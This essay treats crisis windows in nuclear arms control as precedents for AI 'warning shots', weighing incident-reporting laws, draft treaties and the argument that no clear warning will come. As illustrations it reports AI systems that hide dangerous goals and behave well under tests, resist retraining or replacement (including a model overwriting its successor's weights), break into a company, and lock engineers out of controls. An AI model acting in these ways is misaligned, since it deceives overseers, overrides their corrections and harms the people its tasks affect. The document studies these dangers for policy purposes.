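# Crisis windows in nuclear arms control and the debate over AI warning shots

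## What crisis windows and warning shots are

A crisis window is a short period after a shock in which governments can adopt a policy that politics had previously blocked. The best-known example is the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks in Geneva on a nuclear test ban in October 1958, but four years later they still had no treaty. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought Washington and Moscow close to nuclear war. Within ten months, in August 1963, the three governments signed the treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. This timing alone does not show whether the crisis helped them reach agreement.

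Two later episodes raise the same question. During the war scare of autumn 1983, some Soviet officials may have feared a Western attack. Four years later, in the INF Treaty of December 1987, the two superpowers agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range. Governments adopted two international conventions on nuclear accidents five months after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 26 April 1986. Four years is a long time for a crisis window, and the order of events does not prove in any of these cases that the crisis caused the agreement.

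People who want to restrain AI development are interested in such precedents because their own policy is blocked. Some of them want governments to halt work on more capable systems before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The question is whether a serious AI accident could help that proposal as the Cuban missile crisis may have helped the test ban. Political scientists had studied whether crises help blocked policies pass for decades before anyone asked this about AI.

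### Kingdon's three streams

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the American political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that run mostly independently of one another. He rejected the idea that it runs in order, with a government noticing a problem, officials drawing up options and a minister picking one. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces his idea to the "garbage can" model of 1972, in which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen described organisations as full of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

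In the problem stream, many problems compete for the attention of people who can attend to only a few. A worsening statistic or a bad report on an existing programme can draw attention to one, but often it takes a disaster. Even a disaster may not hold attention for long unless it confirms a worry that was, in Kingdon's phrase, "already in the back of people's minds".

The policy stream is much slower. Researchers, legislative staff, officials and interest groups make proposals, criticise them and revise them, a process Kingdon called "softening". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, say that to survive it, a proposal must seem workable to specialists and fit their values. Its costs must also be tolerable, the public (or the part of it that counts) must accept it, and there must be a reasonable chance that elected politicians will listen. This process takes far longer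 than public attention lasts, so people who start drafting only when the problem arises will usually finish too late.

The politics stream concerns motive and opportunity. Politicians may change their minds because they sense that the national mood has shifted, or because interest groups pressure them. Often policy doesn't change until a new government takes office or the balance of power in the legislature changes.

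A window opens when the three streams meet, but someone still has to attach a proposal to the problem. Kingdon called this person a policy entrepreneur, such as a politician or the leader of a campaign group, who keeps a favoured proposal ready until a suitable problem comes along. The proposal may be older than the problem and may have been written for a different one. On this account, most windows close before anyone uses them. Cairney and Zahariadis add that policymakers may give a problem sustained attention only when they know that a solution already exists. If so, having a policy ready helps to keep the window open.

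Seen this way, the stalled talks of 1958 to 1962 could count as softening, and the missile crisis as the event that changed the politics. This reading calls for caution, because after any success one can go back and find a problem, a solution and a favourable mood. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, count 334 articles that applied the framework between 2014 and 2022, and report the complaint that scholars use Kingdon's terms without sharing his definitions. Kingdon also built the model on American federal policymaking. An arms treaty needs windows in at least two capitals at once, and the original model doesn't explain why they would open together.

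### What makes an event a focusing event

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely for the push that gets a problem noticed. It could be a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or something that happened to a policymaker personally. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*, defined the term more strictly. Under his 1997 definition, reproduced in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals that harm could come, and the harm falls on a definable place or community of interest. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

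The last condition excludes the most frightening alarms of 1983. They meet most of the other conditions, but the public did not hear of them until years later.

Birkland called these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will draw, or whether anything will follow. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States also draw intense attention, but they seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues attribute the difference to conflict. When an issue already divides people bitterly, each camp floods the debate with its own account of the problem, partly to crowd out the other camp. They also cite research suggesting that a single event rarely opens a window, and that windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity,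 and Time*, a 2019 conference paper, Birkland revised his earlier view in the same direction. An event can create the conditions for breaking a deadlock, but he no longer thinks it reliably teaches people what the real problem was.

Scholars disagree about how broadly the concept applies. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a 2026 article, treats the Covid-19 pandemic as a prime example. DeLeo and colleagues say the pandemic does not fit, because it built up over weeks, spread everywhere, and did not surprise experts. They argue that people learn about such threats mostly from indicators, in this case the rising counts of cases and deaths, though they concede that a fast enough rise can work much like a shock. The dispute matters for AI because its capabilities also grow in steps that specialists measure and often predict, and people may get used to each step before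 the next. Political scientists would call this habituation, and AI writers often call it "frog boiling".

### Why windows close

The usual explanation for why windows are short predates Kingdon's book. In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that American public attention to domestic problems follows an "issue-attention cycle", in which a problem suddenly becomes prominent, stays prominent briefly, and fades while still largely unresolved.

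Downs divided the cycle into five stages. In the first, the problem alarms some experts but not the public, though conditions are often worse than they will be once it is widely discussed. The second is "alarmed discovery", when the public, often after a dramatic event, becomes worried about the problem but confident that society can fix it quickly. In the third, people begin to see what fixing it would require. Part of that is money, but Downs put more weight on the fact that many problems come from arrangements that benefit somebody, often millions of people. His example was the car, which causes congestion and smog but which people keep buying. In the fourth stage, some people grow discouraged, some avoid the subject because it frightens them, and others get bored, while a newer problem enters its own stage of alarm. In the fifth, the old problem gets only occasional attention.

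So the time to adopt a costly policy is after people become alarmed and before they start counting the costs. According to Birkland, advocates of change therefore hurry to tie their proposal to the event, while opponents try to delay the debate until attention has shifted from the alarm to the costs.

Downs argued from observation, without data, that the agencies and programmes governments set up during the peak almost always survive it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) provides some data. It covers 2,071 changes in the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, counting each time an agency began, ended or replaced another. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade. In defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport, activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. These counts don't measure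 whether the agencies did any good, and a growing government would raise the later numbers anyway. Still, the finding suggests that even a window that closes early can leave behind an institution that governments can use in the next crisis.

### Warning shots

In writing about AI, a warning shot is an event, short of the feared catastrophe, that could convince decision-makers that the catastrophe is possible, and so might open a crisis window. Authors differ on which events count. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as "a non-existential public display of misalignment", where misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, also counts cases in which the system does what a malicious user asks, such as helping to create a pandemic.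 The distinction matters because a terrorist's use of AI points towards tighter safeguards on who can do what with a model, whereas a system that escapes its developers' control points towards not building such systems yet.

The term also covers events that have little in common as evidence:

- Actual harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that cuts off water or power. This is the hardest kind to ignore, but people have to suffer before anyone learns from it.
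- A near miss, an event that could have become a disaster but did not. Staff might catch an AI system in the act of copying its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to a computer outside the developer's control.
- An alarming test result. Researchers might demonstrate, under controlled conditions, that AI tools greatly increase the number of people who could make a dangerous pathogen. Such a result can come early and hurt nobody, and for the same reason a sceptic can call it artificial.
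- A startling new capability, where nothing has gone wrong at all. An AI system that found exploitable weaknesses in widely used encryption would qualify. So, arguably, did the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which alarmed some people and made a great many others want to invest.

Only harm and near misses clearly fit Birkland's definition, and a near miss fits only if the public hears about it. Among the Cold War cases, the missile crisis and the alarms of 1983 were near misses and Chernobyl was a disaster, so none of them shows what governments do when the warning comes from a laboratory test.

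The EA Forum's *Warning shot* page, an index of posts on the subject, includes a 2023 proposal to speak of "risk awareness moments" instead. A risk awareness moment is the point after which concern about extreme AI risks is so high, among the people who matter for a given decision, that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. An accident, a persuasive book or a slow change of opinion might bring it about. One audience can reach it without another. The heads of a few AI companies might get there long before the public does, which could be enough for an agreement among companies but not for passing a law. In Kingdon's terms, a warning shot belongs to the problem stream, while a risk awareness moment is much closer to the politics stream, and either can occur without the other.

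### Where the disagreement lies

Among people who want AI development restrained, some want to draft policies and build support for them now, so that governments can adopt them after a serious AI incident. Others expect no clear warning before it is too late to act, and want governments to act on the evidence that already exists. A third group thinks a warning may well come but that governments will respond badly, by speeding up AI development or passing whatever is easiest. These doubts are not new. The EA Forum index lists Eliezer Yudkowsky's "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" from 2017 and Nate Soares's "Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much" from 2022. The positions are compatible, since someone can doubt that a warning will come and still think that having a bill ready is a worthwhile precaution.

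Two papers disagree about whether a warning would come in time. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that early writers on AI safety were too quick to assume that things would go from "seems fine" to lost with little in between. AI systems have turned out to be strong in some areas and weak in others, which leaves more room for a system to misbehave visibly before it can do irreparable damage. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* says it is quite plausible that no warning will produce an adequate response.

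People also have to recognise a timely warning as one. The LessWrong post raises the questions of whether the event would be sudden, whether it would surprise its audience, and whether people would accept that AI caused it (the problem of attribution). Some evidence suggests that committed sceptics would be hard to persuade. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, another LessWrong post, cites a study in which sceptics said how they would respond to a series of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. Their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.10 to 0.25 percent, which is more than double but still very low. These answers were about a hypothetical, though, and people who had lived through such a disaster might answer differently.

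Even people who recognise the danger may not choose restraint. The LessWrong post treats "backlash" against AI development as a separate condition, because fear of AI-driven attacks could just as easily lead a government to buy more AI for defence.

Kingdon's model implies that preparation changes the result of a crisis, and the LessWrong post also says that a well-formed policy with well-placed advocates could matter a great deal. But the post leaves this condition out when it grades possible AI disasters, because a policy's readiness depends almost entirely on what advocates have done beforehand rather than on the disaster.

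## The case for preparing policies before an AI incident

People who want AI policies drafted before an incident argue that officials in a crisis have no time to design their own. They expect those officials to adopt policies that have already been written, from people the officials already know.

In a memo written for an event in early 2026 and later posted online, an AI policy advocate argued that readers should prepare for a "February 2020 moment", when AI policy suddenly becomes the most important issue in the world, as Covid-19 did. The memo gives three examples of how American officials responded to past crises. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they turned existing reports on intelligence and law enforcement reform into law. In the financial crisis of 2008, Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, drew on his academic career studying financial panics and the Great Depression,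 while Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner drew on their market experience and contacts. In 2020, Anthony Fauci drew on thirty years of epidemic expertise and relationships.

When the author asked people in AI policy about their own plans for a crisis, they typically said they would fly to Washington and talk to everyone they knew. The memo instead proposes a runbook, a list of specific tasks that staff could start at once. Each organisation would write one for the one to three crises it thinks most likely to make AI the top issue in American life, and revise it twice a year. Writing the list also helps staff find gaps in their preparation. If one task is to brief a committee chair and nobody in the organisation knows the chair's staff, someone should meet them now. Some readers told the author that such planning helped them in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company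 Hugging Face.

The author expects most organisations to plan for the wrong crisis, but thinks an imperfect plan is still better than none. That is plausible for the preparations every crisis needs, such as contacts and a spokesperson, but less so for the policy itself, since misuse and loss of control call for different remedies.

### Laws that came out of a drawer

In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm sees the same pattern in American legislation. In 2008 Congress passed the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the bank rescue, within days, relying largely on a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis. Within weeks of 9/11, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the public learned of the 2020 SolarWinds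 hack, and Congress drew heavily on them for a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.

These cases are better evidence for having a draft ready than for advocates' chances of getting theirs adopted. As gabsherm notes, all three laws came from relationships inside government. Outsiders would need years to earn the trust of legislative staff, and would have to circulate proposals short enough to serve as the starting point for a negotiation. AI companies are well ahead of them, with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI, so a safety group's draft is unlikely to be the only one lawmakers consider. The cyber law also took more than a year to pass after the hack, which suggests that having a text ready doesn't guarantee quick passage.

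Preparation also does not guarantee good policy. The memo lists the Iraq war among the results of 9/11, because officials entered that crisis, too, with an enemy already in mind. Drafting early can reduce this danger, but only if the drafters publish their text and let critics challenge it while there is still time to change it.

### Why advocates expect a warning at all

A policy prepared in advance is of little use if the first serious AI incident leaves no chance to respond, as Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and other early writers on AI safety tended to expect. They thought a system capable of seizing power would also be able to behave well until it was strong enough to succeed.

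Advocates of preparation reply that this reasoning assumes a system can wait without putting its goals at risk. AI companies retrain and replace their models frequently. A model with goals its developers did not intend might expect retraining to change those goals, or its replacement not to share them. It would then have a reason to act early, while still too weak to succeed, perhaps by clumsily trying to take over some of the company's computers. Uneven abilities make this more likely, since the model may overrate its chances. A slowdown in progress would also raise the odds of such an incident, because it would lengthen the period in which systems can cause serious trouble but not an irreversible disaster.

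Proponents acknowledge a gap in the argument. A model confident of passing its goals on to its successor would have much less reason to hurry, so they conclude only that a visible warning is likely enough to plan for.

### The first 72 hours

Another group of AI safety writers has proposed projects for turning a warning shot into international cooperation. They start with detection, because some warnings will reach outsiders in time only if the means to detect them already exist. AI companies hold the best evidence but have the most to lose from publishing it, so the group wants capability tests, incident reports, monitoring of large computing clusters and channels for whistleblowers in place beforehand. To make people less likely to grow used to worrying test results, they suggest that government AI institutes gather them into one prominent report every six months instead of releasing them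 a few at a time.

Once an incident is detected, people dispute what it means. Communications researchers distinguish an episodic frame, in which one company or one model failed, from a thematic frame, in which the failure reveals something about how the whole industry builds AI. The group claims that leading news organisations largely settle which frame prevails within 48 to 72 hours. The distinction is standard, but the number of hours is better treated as a working deadline than as a measured constant. The group imagines clear proof that Covid-19 had leaked from a laboratory. Governments might have agreed to halt research that makes viruses more dangerous, or they might equally have expanded their own programmes and made them more secretive.

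So the group wants advocates to decide beforehand who will write the public explanation, who will brief policymakers, which outside experts will vouch for it and which foreign officials to call. Advocates should also have one specific policy request ready, along with answers to the bad ideas others will propose. Ben Norman's review of past disasters also lists ready-made solutions among five conditions for international agreement. The group stresses that nobody should try to cause a warning shot and that no strategy should depend on one. This partly answers the activist Holly Elmore's objection to hoping for disaster.

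Acting quickly is risky, however. Three days after a blackout, investigators may not know whether an AI system caused it. If advocates blame AI and the cause turns out to be a faulty software update, they and everyone associated with them will find it harder to be taken seriously next time. The memo accepts this risk but expects that fear of embarrassment will make people act too late rather than too early. It would be safer to ask first for something that is justified whatever the cause, such as an order to preserve the system's logs and let outsiders examine them, and to save the larger request until the cause is clear.

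### Incident reporting

Ortega (2025) has already drafted that smaller request in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, which proposes a law that would apply before, during and after an incident. Before releasing a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time), a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system poses no unacceptable danger. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that document. For example, if the company had claimed that nobody could trick the model into helping with a cyberattack, and then discovered that someone had used it to prepare one against the electricity grid, it would have an incident to report even if the attack never took place.

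The company would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency would coordinate containment, for instance by warning the grid operator. Later it could demand records and access to the model to find the root cause, and then order every relevant company to fix the same weakness.

Ortega took these features from existing American rules. Nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and laboratories must report the escape of a genetically engineered organism within 24 hours. The rules also cover near misses. In 2024 the operator of a Connecticut nuclear plant reported that a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a coming meltdown.

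The definition gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible, since fewer claims mean fewer incidents. Ortega suggests that the agency could prevent this by reviewing each case before release. A larger problem is that the proposal covers only systems already released to the public. OpenAI was still testing its models when they broke into Hugging Face, so the regime as drafted would probably not have required a report. Ortega mentions that companies could also write cases for internal use. That looks less optional after 2026, which illustrates how a policy prepared in advance can go out of date.

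Parts of this policy have become law before a disaster. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code gives companies two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

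### Deciding when to tell other governments

An agency that receives a report must also know when the incident concerns other countries. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) points out that it is still unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria that officials would apply in sequence to decide whether to escalate an incident, send an alert or discard the case. Officials would first ask whether AI was a cause and whether an exclusion applies, such as military use. Three kinds of event would then go straight to international escalation, even if nobody had been hurt: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft or leak of a model's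 weights, and the developer's loss of control over a system. For everything else, officials would ask whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it can be reversed, and whether the incident was a near miss that exposed a wider weakness.

The team tried the criteria on ten incidents. Under the criteria, five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. They also flagged a wave of sexual deepfakes made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour, but only because officials could assess the images as a group. A case of an autonomous agent pursuing its own strategy led only to an alert, which people worried about loss of control may find too mild.

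The exercise also exposed a flaw in the Californian law. A company whose model weights are stolen must report the theft only if death, injury or property damage follows, and the company may never find out whether it did. Gomez and colleagues would require escalation as soon as the weights are stolen, much as governments must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox.

### Plans that a test result can trigger

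A government could also act on a laboratory test result, if it had decided in advance which results would count as a warning. Frontier safety policies apply this idea to developers. In such a policy, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test for, what level of each would be alarming, and what it will do when a model reaches that level. Zhang and colleagues want China to make these policies compulsory. China's emergency law already divides the response to any disaster into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery, and its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Setting the thresholds would be part of prevention, and repeated testing would be part of monitoring. A voluntary framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already has "yellow lines", which call for more oversight, and "red lines",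 which can stop further development or release.

This approach suits a danger that grows step by step, because the developer commits itself before people have got used to the previous step. Its weakness is that a company that stops at its own limit may lose ground to competitors that don't. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry on 30 November 2026, citing the competitive disadvantage of pausing its own work in September as a reason for common standards. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each shared threshold, the first of which would concern whether they can reliably monitor what a model does.

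### Draft treaties

The most ambitious ready-made policies are treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) remarked that few people had tried to write one. The most detailed text since then is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The paper admits that the political will for its proposal does not exist. MIRI published it because leaders who suddenly want to act will need measures they can negotiate and adopt quickly.

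The draft limits training by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is strict enough to prohibit training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 again, since it took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Countries would move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspectors. The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. The United States and China would govern the arrangement by consensus, and other countries would join later.

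Many of the mechanisms in MIRI's draft agreement come from nuclear arms control. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) traces the rules on gathering chips in known places to START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons, and some of the monitoring of chip factories to the INF Treaty. The draft also lets states attack facilities that are developing superintelligence if other methods fail. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan gives up benefits from AI and the American lead, and risks exposing secrets to inspectors.

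Even willing governments could not put all this into effect in a month, because they would first have to find the chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) therefore recommends that governments build an "off switch" now, meaning the legal, technical and institutional means to halt AI development, and decide later whether to use it. MIRI likewise thinks a crisis or near miss could suddenly produce political will, but doesn't expect governments to adopt the full treaty immediately. They might begin by jointly promising not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels and tell each other about large training runs before negotiating limits.

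The drafts say little about how a halt would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. He recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation set up at the start would specify the conditions for safe development. Countries could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the time it took to build the fastest-constructed frontier data centre so far. MIRI's draft requires twelve months. These terms matter because a government is more likely to sign in a hurry if it can see a way out.

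Advocates also disagree about what to ask for. AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, would delay superintelligence until 2040 while making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. MIRI's draft would forbid sharing some of that research. In Britain, Alex Sobel MP introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). ControlAI's Andrea Miotti has also given a draft to American congressional offices. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti dismisses the AI companies' calls to "pace" development as no answer to the threat.

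Some advocates want to agree on a joint policy request before an incident. Others fear that a forced consensus would hide uncertainty about what works. Advocates might find it easier to agree on the order of steps than on the final goal. For example, incident reports and a register of large chip clusters would help both those who want a permanent ban and those who want limits that rise as safeguards improve.

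### One policy over a year

The incident regime is small enough to follow from start to finish. In this wholly invented example, a bill to create it is before a legislature but has never come to a vote.

On a Monday, an AI agent sold to run industrial equipment locks a water utility's engineers out of their own control system. The agent had instructions to prevent interruptions, and it treated the engineers' attempt to update it as one. Two hundred thousand people have no running water for eleven hours, but nobody dies. No law requires the company that sells the agent to tell the government, and the utility reports a software fault. On Tuesday an employee contacts a journalist, and the company calls the episode a configuration error in one product. Advocates reply with published tests in which other companies' models did much the same, and ask for the logs to be preserved. By Wednesday evening,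 the sponsor of a bill written before the incident is circulating a two-page summary of it. The committee chair's staff read the bill last autumn, so they know whom to phone.

In the second week the committee holds a hearing. The industry has brought its own draft, which makes reporting voluntary, and members compare the two drafts. To win votes, the sponsor gives up the agency's power to order changes at every company but keeps the 24-hour deadline and the right to see records. The bill passes in the fourth week.

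The agency spends most of the year hiring investigators, while companies write their national security cases. In the ninth month, another company finds that its AI agent tried and failed to lock out an administrator. The company notifies the agency six hours later, and after twenty days, with the incident contained, the agency asks for the full logs. (Ortega uses the same intervals in a hypothetical attack on the electricity grid.) The incident gets little press coverage, but the agency now knows about a weakness that has hurt nobody.

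Without the draft, the committee might have spent that first month arguing over how to define an incident. Even with the draft, the timetable is optimistic, given how long Congress took to act after SolarWinds. The new law also doesn't limit how capable a system anyone may train. People who want a halt would have gained better evidence and an agency that will probably last longer than the public's interest.

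### What preparation is worth

A rough calculation shows where the disagreement lies. The value of preparing a policy is roughly

chance of a timely event × chance that people recognise it × difference a ready policy makes.

The numbers in this example are invented. An advocate might put the chance of a serious incident that comes early enough at 40 percent, and the chance that decision-makers recognise it for what it is at 50 percent. She thinks governments would then adopt effective restraints 25 percent of the time with a policy ready and 10 percent of the time without one. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.5 by the difference of 0.15 gives 0.03, so preparation raises the overall chance of effective restraint by three percentage points, which would be very good value for the cost of a few salaries and some lawyers' fees.

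A sceptic might put the same quantities at 10 percent, 20 percent and 5 points, which gives a tenth of a percentage point.

The formula leaves out at least two effects. Better detection and framing would also make recognition more likely. If they raised the advocate's figure for recognition from 50 percent to 60, her total would rise from three points to four (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.25, minus 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.10). Planning for the wrong crisis would lower the total. If it halved the difference the policy makes, her original three points would become one and a half.

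The risk of false alarms reduces the expected benefit of preparation. Suppose preparation creates a 20 percent chance of a false alarm, and the resulting loss of credibility would lower the chance of restraint by two percentage points. The expected loss is 0.4 points. Under the advocate's assumptions, preparation still raises the chance of restraint by 2.6 points, but under the sceptic's it now lowers that chance by 0.3 points.

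The last factor can also be negative, if the ready policy is worse than what governments would otherwise have done. Advocates don't always agree on which policies would be worse. Some think that restricting the release of AI systems but not their training would be harmful, because companies would keep building more powerful models that outsiders couldn't examine. Others reply that companies that can't sell their models will attract less investment and so build more slowly.

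## The case that no clear warning will come in time

The view that waiting for a warning is a mistake can rest on any of three claims. An AI system able to cause a catastrophe might give no sign of it beforehand. People might see signs but not recognise them as warnings. Or the signs might grow so gradually that people get used to them. Each claim needs its own evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

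### Systems that hide until they can win

Nick Bostrom gave the first claim its best-known name, the "treacherous turn", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that because developers correct or shut down systems that misbehave, a system whose goals conflict with theirs would do best to cooperate until nobody can stop it.

If a dangerous system can recognise tests and behave well during them, good behaviour is weak evidence of safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers think there is a 20 percent chance that a new system has dangerous hidden goals. A safe system passes their tests 99 percent of the time, and a dangerous one that recognises the tests passes 95 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the chance of hidden goals only from 20 percent to 19 percent. If the dangerous system were worse at hiding its goals and passed only 30 percent of the time, a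 pass would lower the chance to 7 percent. The argument therefore depends heavily on how well such a system can hide its goals.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They argue that danger doesn't grow in proportion to ability. An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids didn't get a tenth of the way to the moon. There may be no stage at which a system is clearly alarming but still harmless.

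They accept that a weaker system might cause a disaster first, but they worry that people would then draw conclusions only about weak systems. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping with a bioweapon, AI companies could say that the model fell for the trick because it wasn't intelligent enough, and offer a more intelligent one as the solution.

Advocates of preparation reply that the prospect of retraining or replacement gives a system reasons to act before it is ready. The record so far supports them. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves list a version of OpenAI's o1 model that tried to overwrite its successor's weights, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face. These incidents are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the claim, that nothing visible will happen until it is too late. They are weaker evidence about future systems, because today's models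 sometimes mistake tests for reality, and a model that could reliably tell the difference might misbehave only where nobody was looking.

### Smoke, but no fire alarm

The best-known argument that people will fail to recognise a warning comes from Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The essay is mostly about signs that AGI is close rather than accidents, but later writers have applied its argument to both.

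Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Of eight groups of three ordinary students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had behaved as students did alone, at least one person would have responded in 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone responded in only 38 percent. Eight groups is a tiny sample, and Yudkowsky cautions that psychology has replication problems, though he had read several replications that found a large effect.

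The usual explanation is that each student tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and sees only people who look calm. A fire alarm solves this problem, even though most alarms are false and smoke is better evidence of fire. When it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would produce many warning signs, all open to dispute, but nothing that would work like a fire alarm.

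He supports this with cases in which even the inventors misjudged how close they were. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. AI researchers did not have settled expectations either. A survey of researchers who had presented at two conferences in 2015 asked when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at all work. The answer was 121 years or 44 years, depending on how the question was worded.

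These examples are selected, and someone could also list technologies that experts thought were close but that never arrived. But such a list would also support Yudkowsky's narrower point that "decades away" feels the same to the person saying it whether or not it is true.

The social half of the argument has held up less well, because expressing alarm has become easier even without a clear warning. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics and a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, and Fortune (2026) reports that he puts the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. Others can agree with him without feeling eccentric, and Yudkowsky now relies on the same mechanism. In an interview for Albergotti (2025), *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, he said that people have long been reluctant to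 sound alarmist, but that at some point someone has to say what is happening and see how the world responds.

The essay also proposes a "law of continued failure". It argues that a country that protects every bank account with a nine-digit password will not become competent when thieves steal a hundred million of the passwords, because a competent country would never have used them. The law is too strong. Congress had been deadlocked over oil pollution for years, but it passed an act soon after the Exxon Valdez spill. In Kingdon's terms, a shock can change the politics without making anyone wiser. The law is more useful as a warning not to expect a government that has ignored a problem to start handling it skilfully.

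### A warning shot as a conclusion

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern makes the related argument that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened some users in 2023. Many people found the threats funny because the chatbot plainly couldn't carry them out, and Mikhail Parakhin of Microsoft treated them as a bug to patch.

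By Gwern's definition, nothing bad happens in a warning shot, so anyone who wants to can take it as proof that the system is harmless. An early attempt at manipulation will probably look incompetent or even endearing, like a small child threatening to kill you. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot is therefore promising only to be convinced by whatever convinces them. Gwern compares this to the near misses of the Cold War, which some people take as evidence that nuclear war nearly happened and others as evidence that it was never going to.

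This definition is narrower than the usual one. People would not find an AI-driven cyberattack endearing if it left a city without water for a week, so Gwern's argument applies mostly to near misses and test results. Deciding beforehand what would count as a warning, as frontier safety policies do, also removes some of the circularity. Some AI safety researchers suggest getting officials to agree before a demonstration that something has to change if it succeeds. The officials could still break the agreement, but they would have to explain why.

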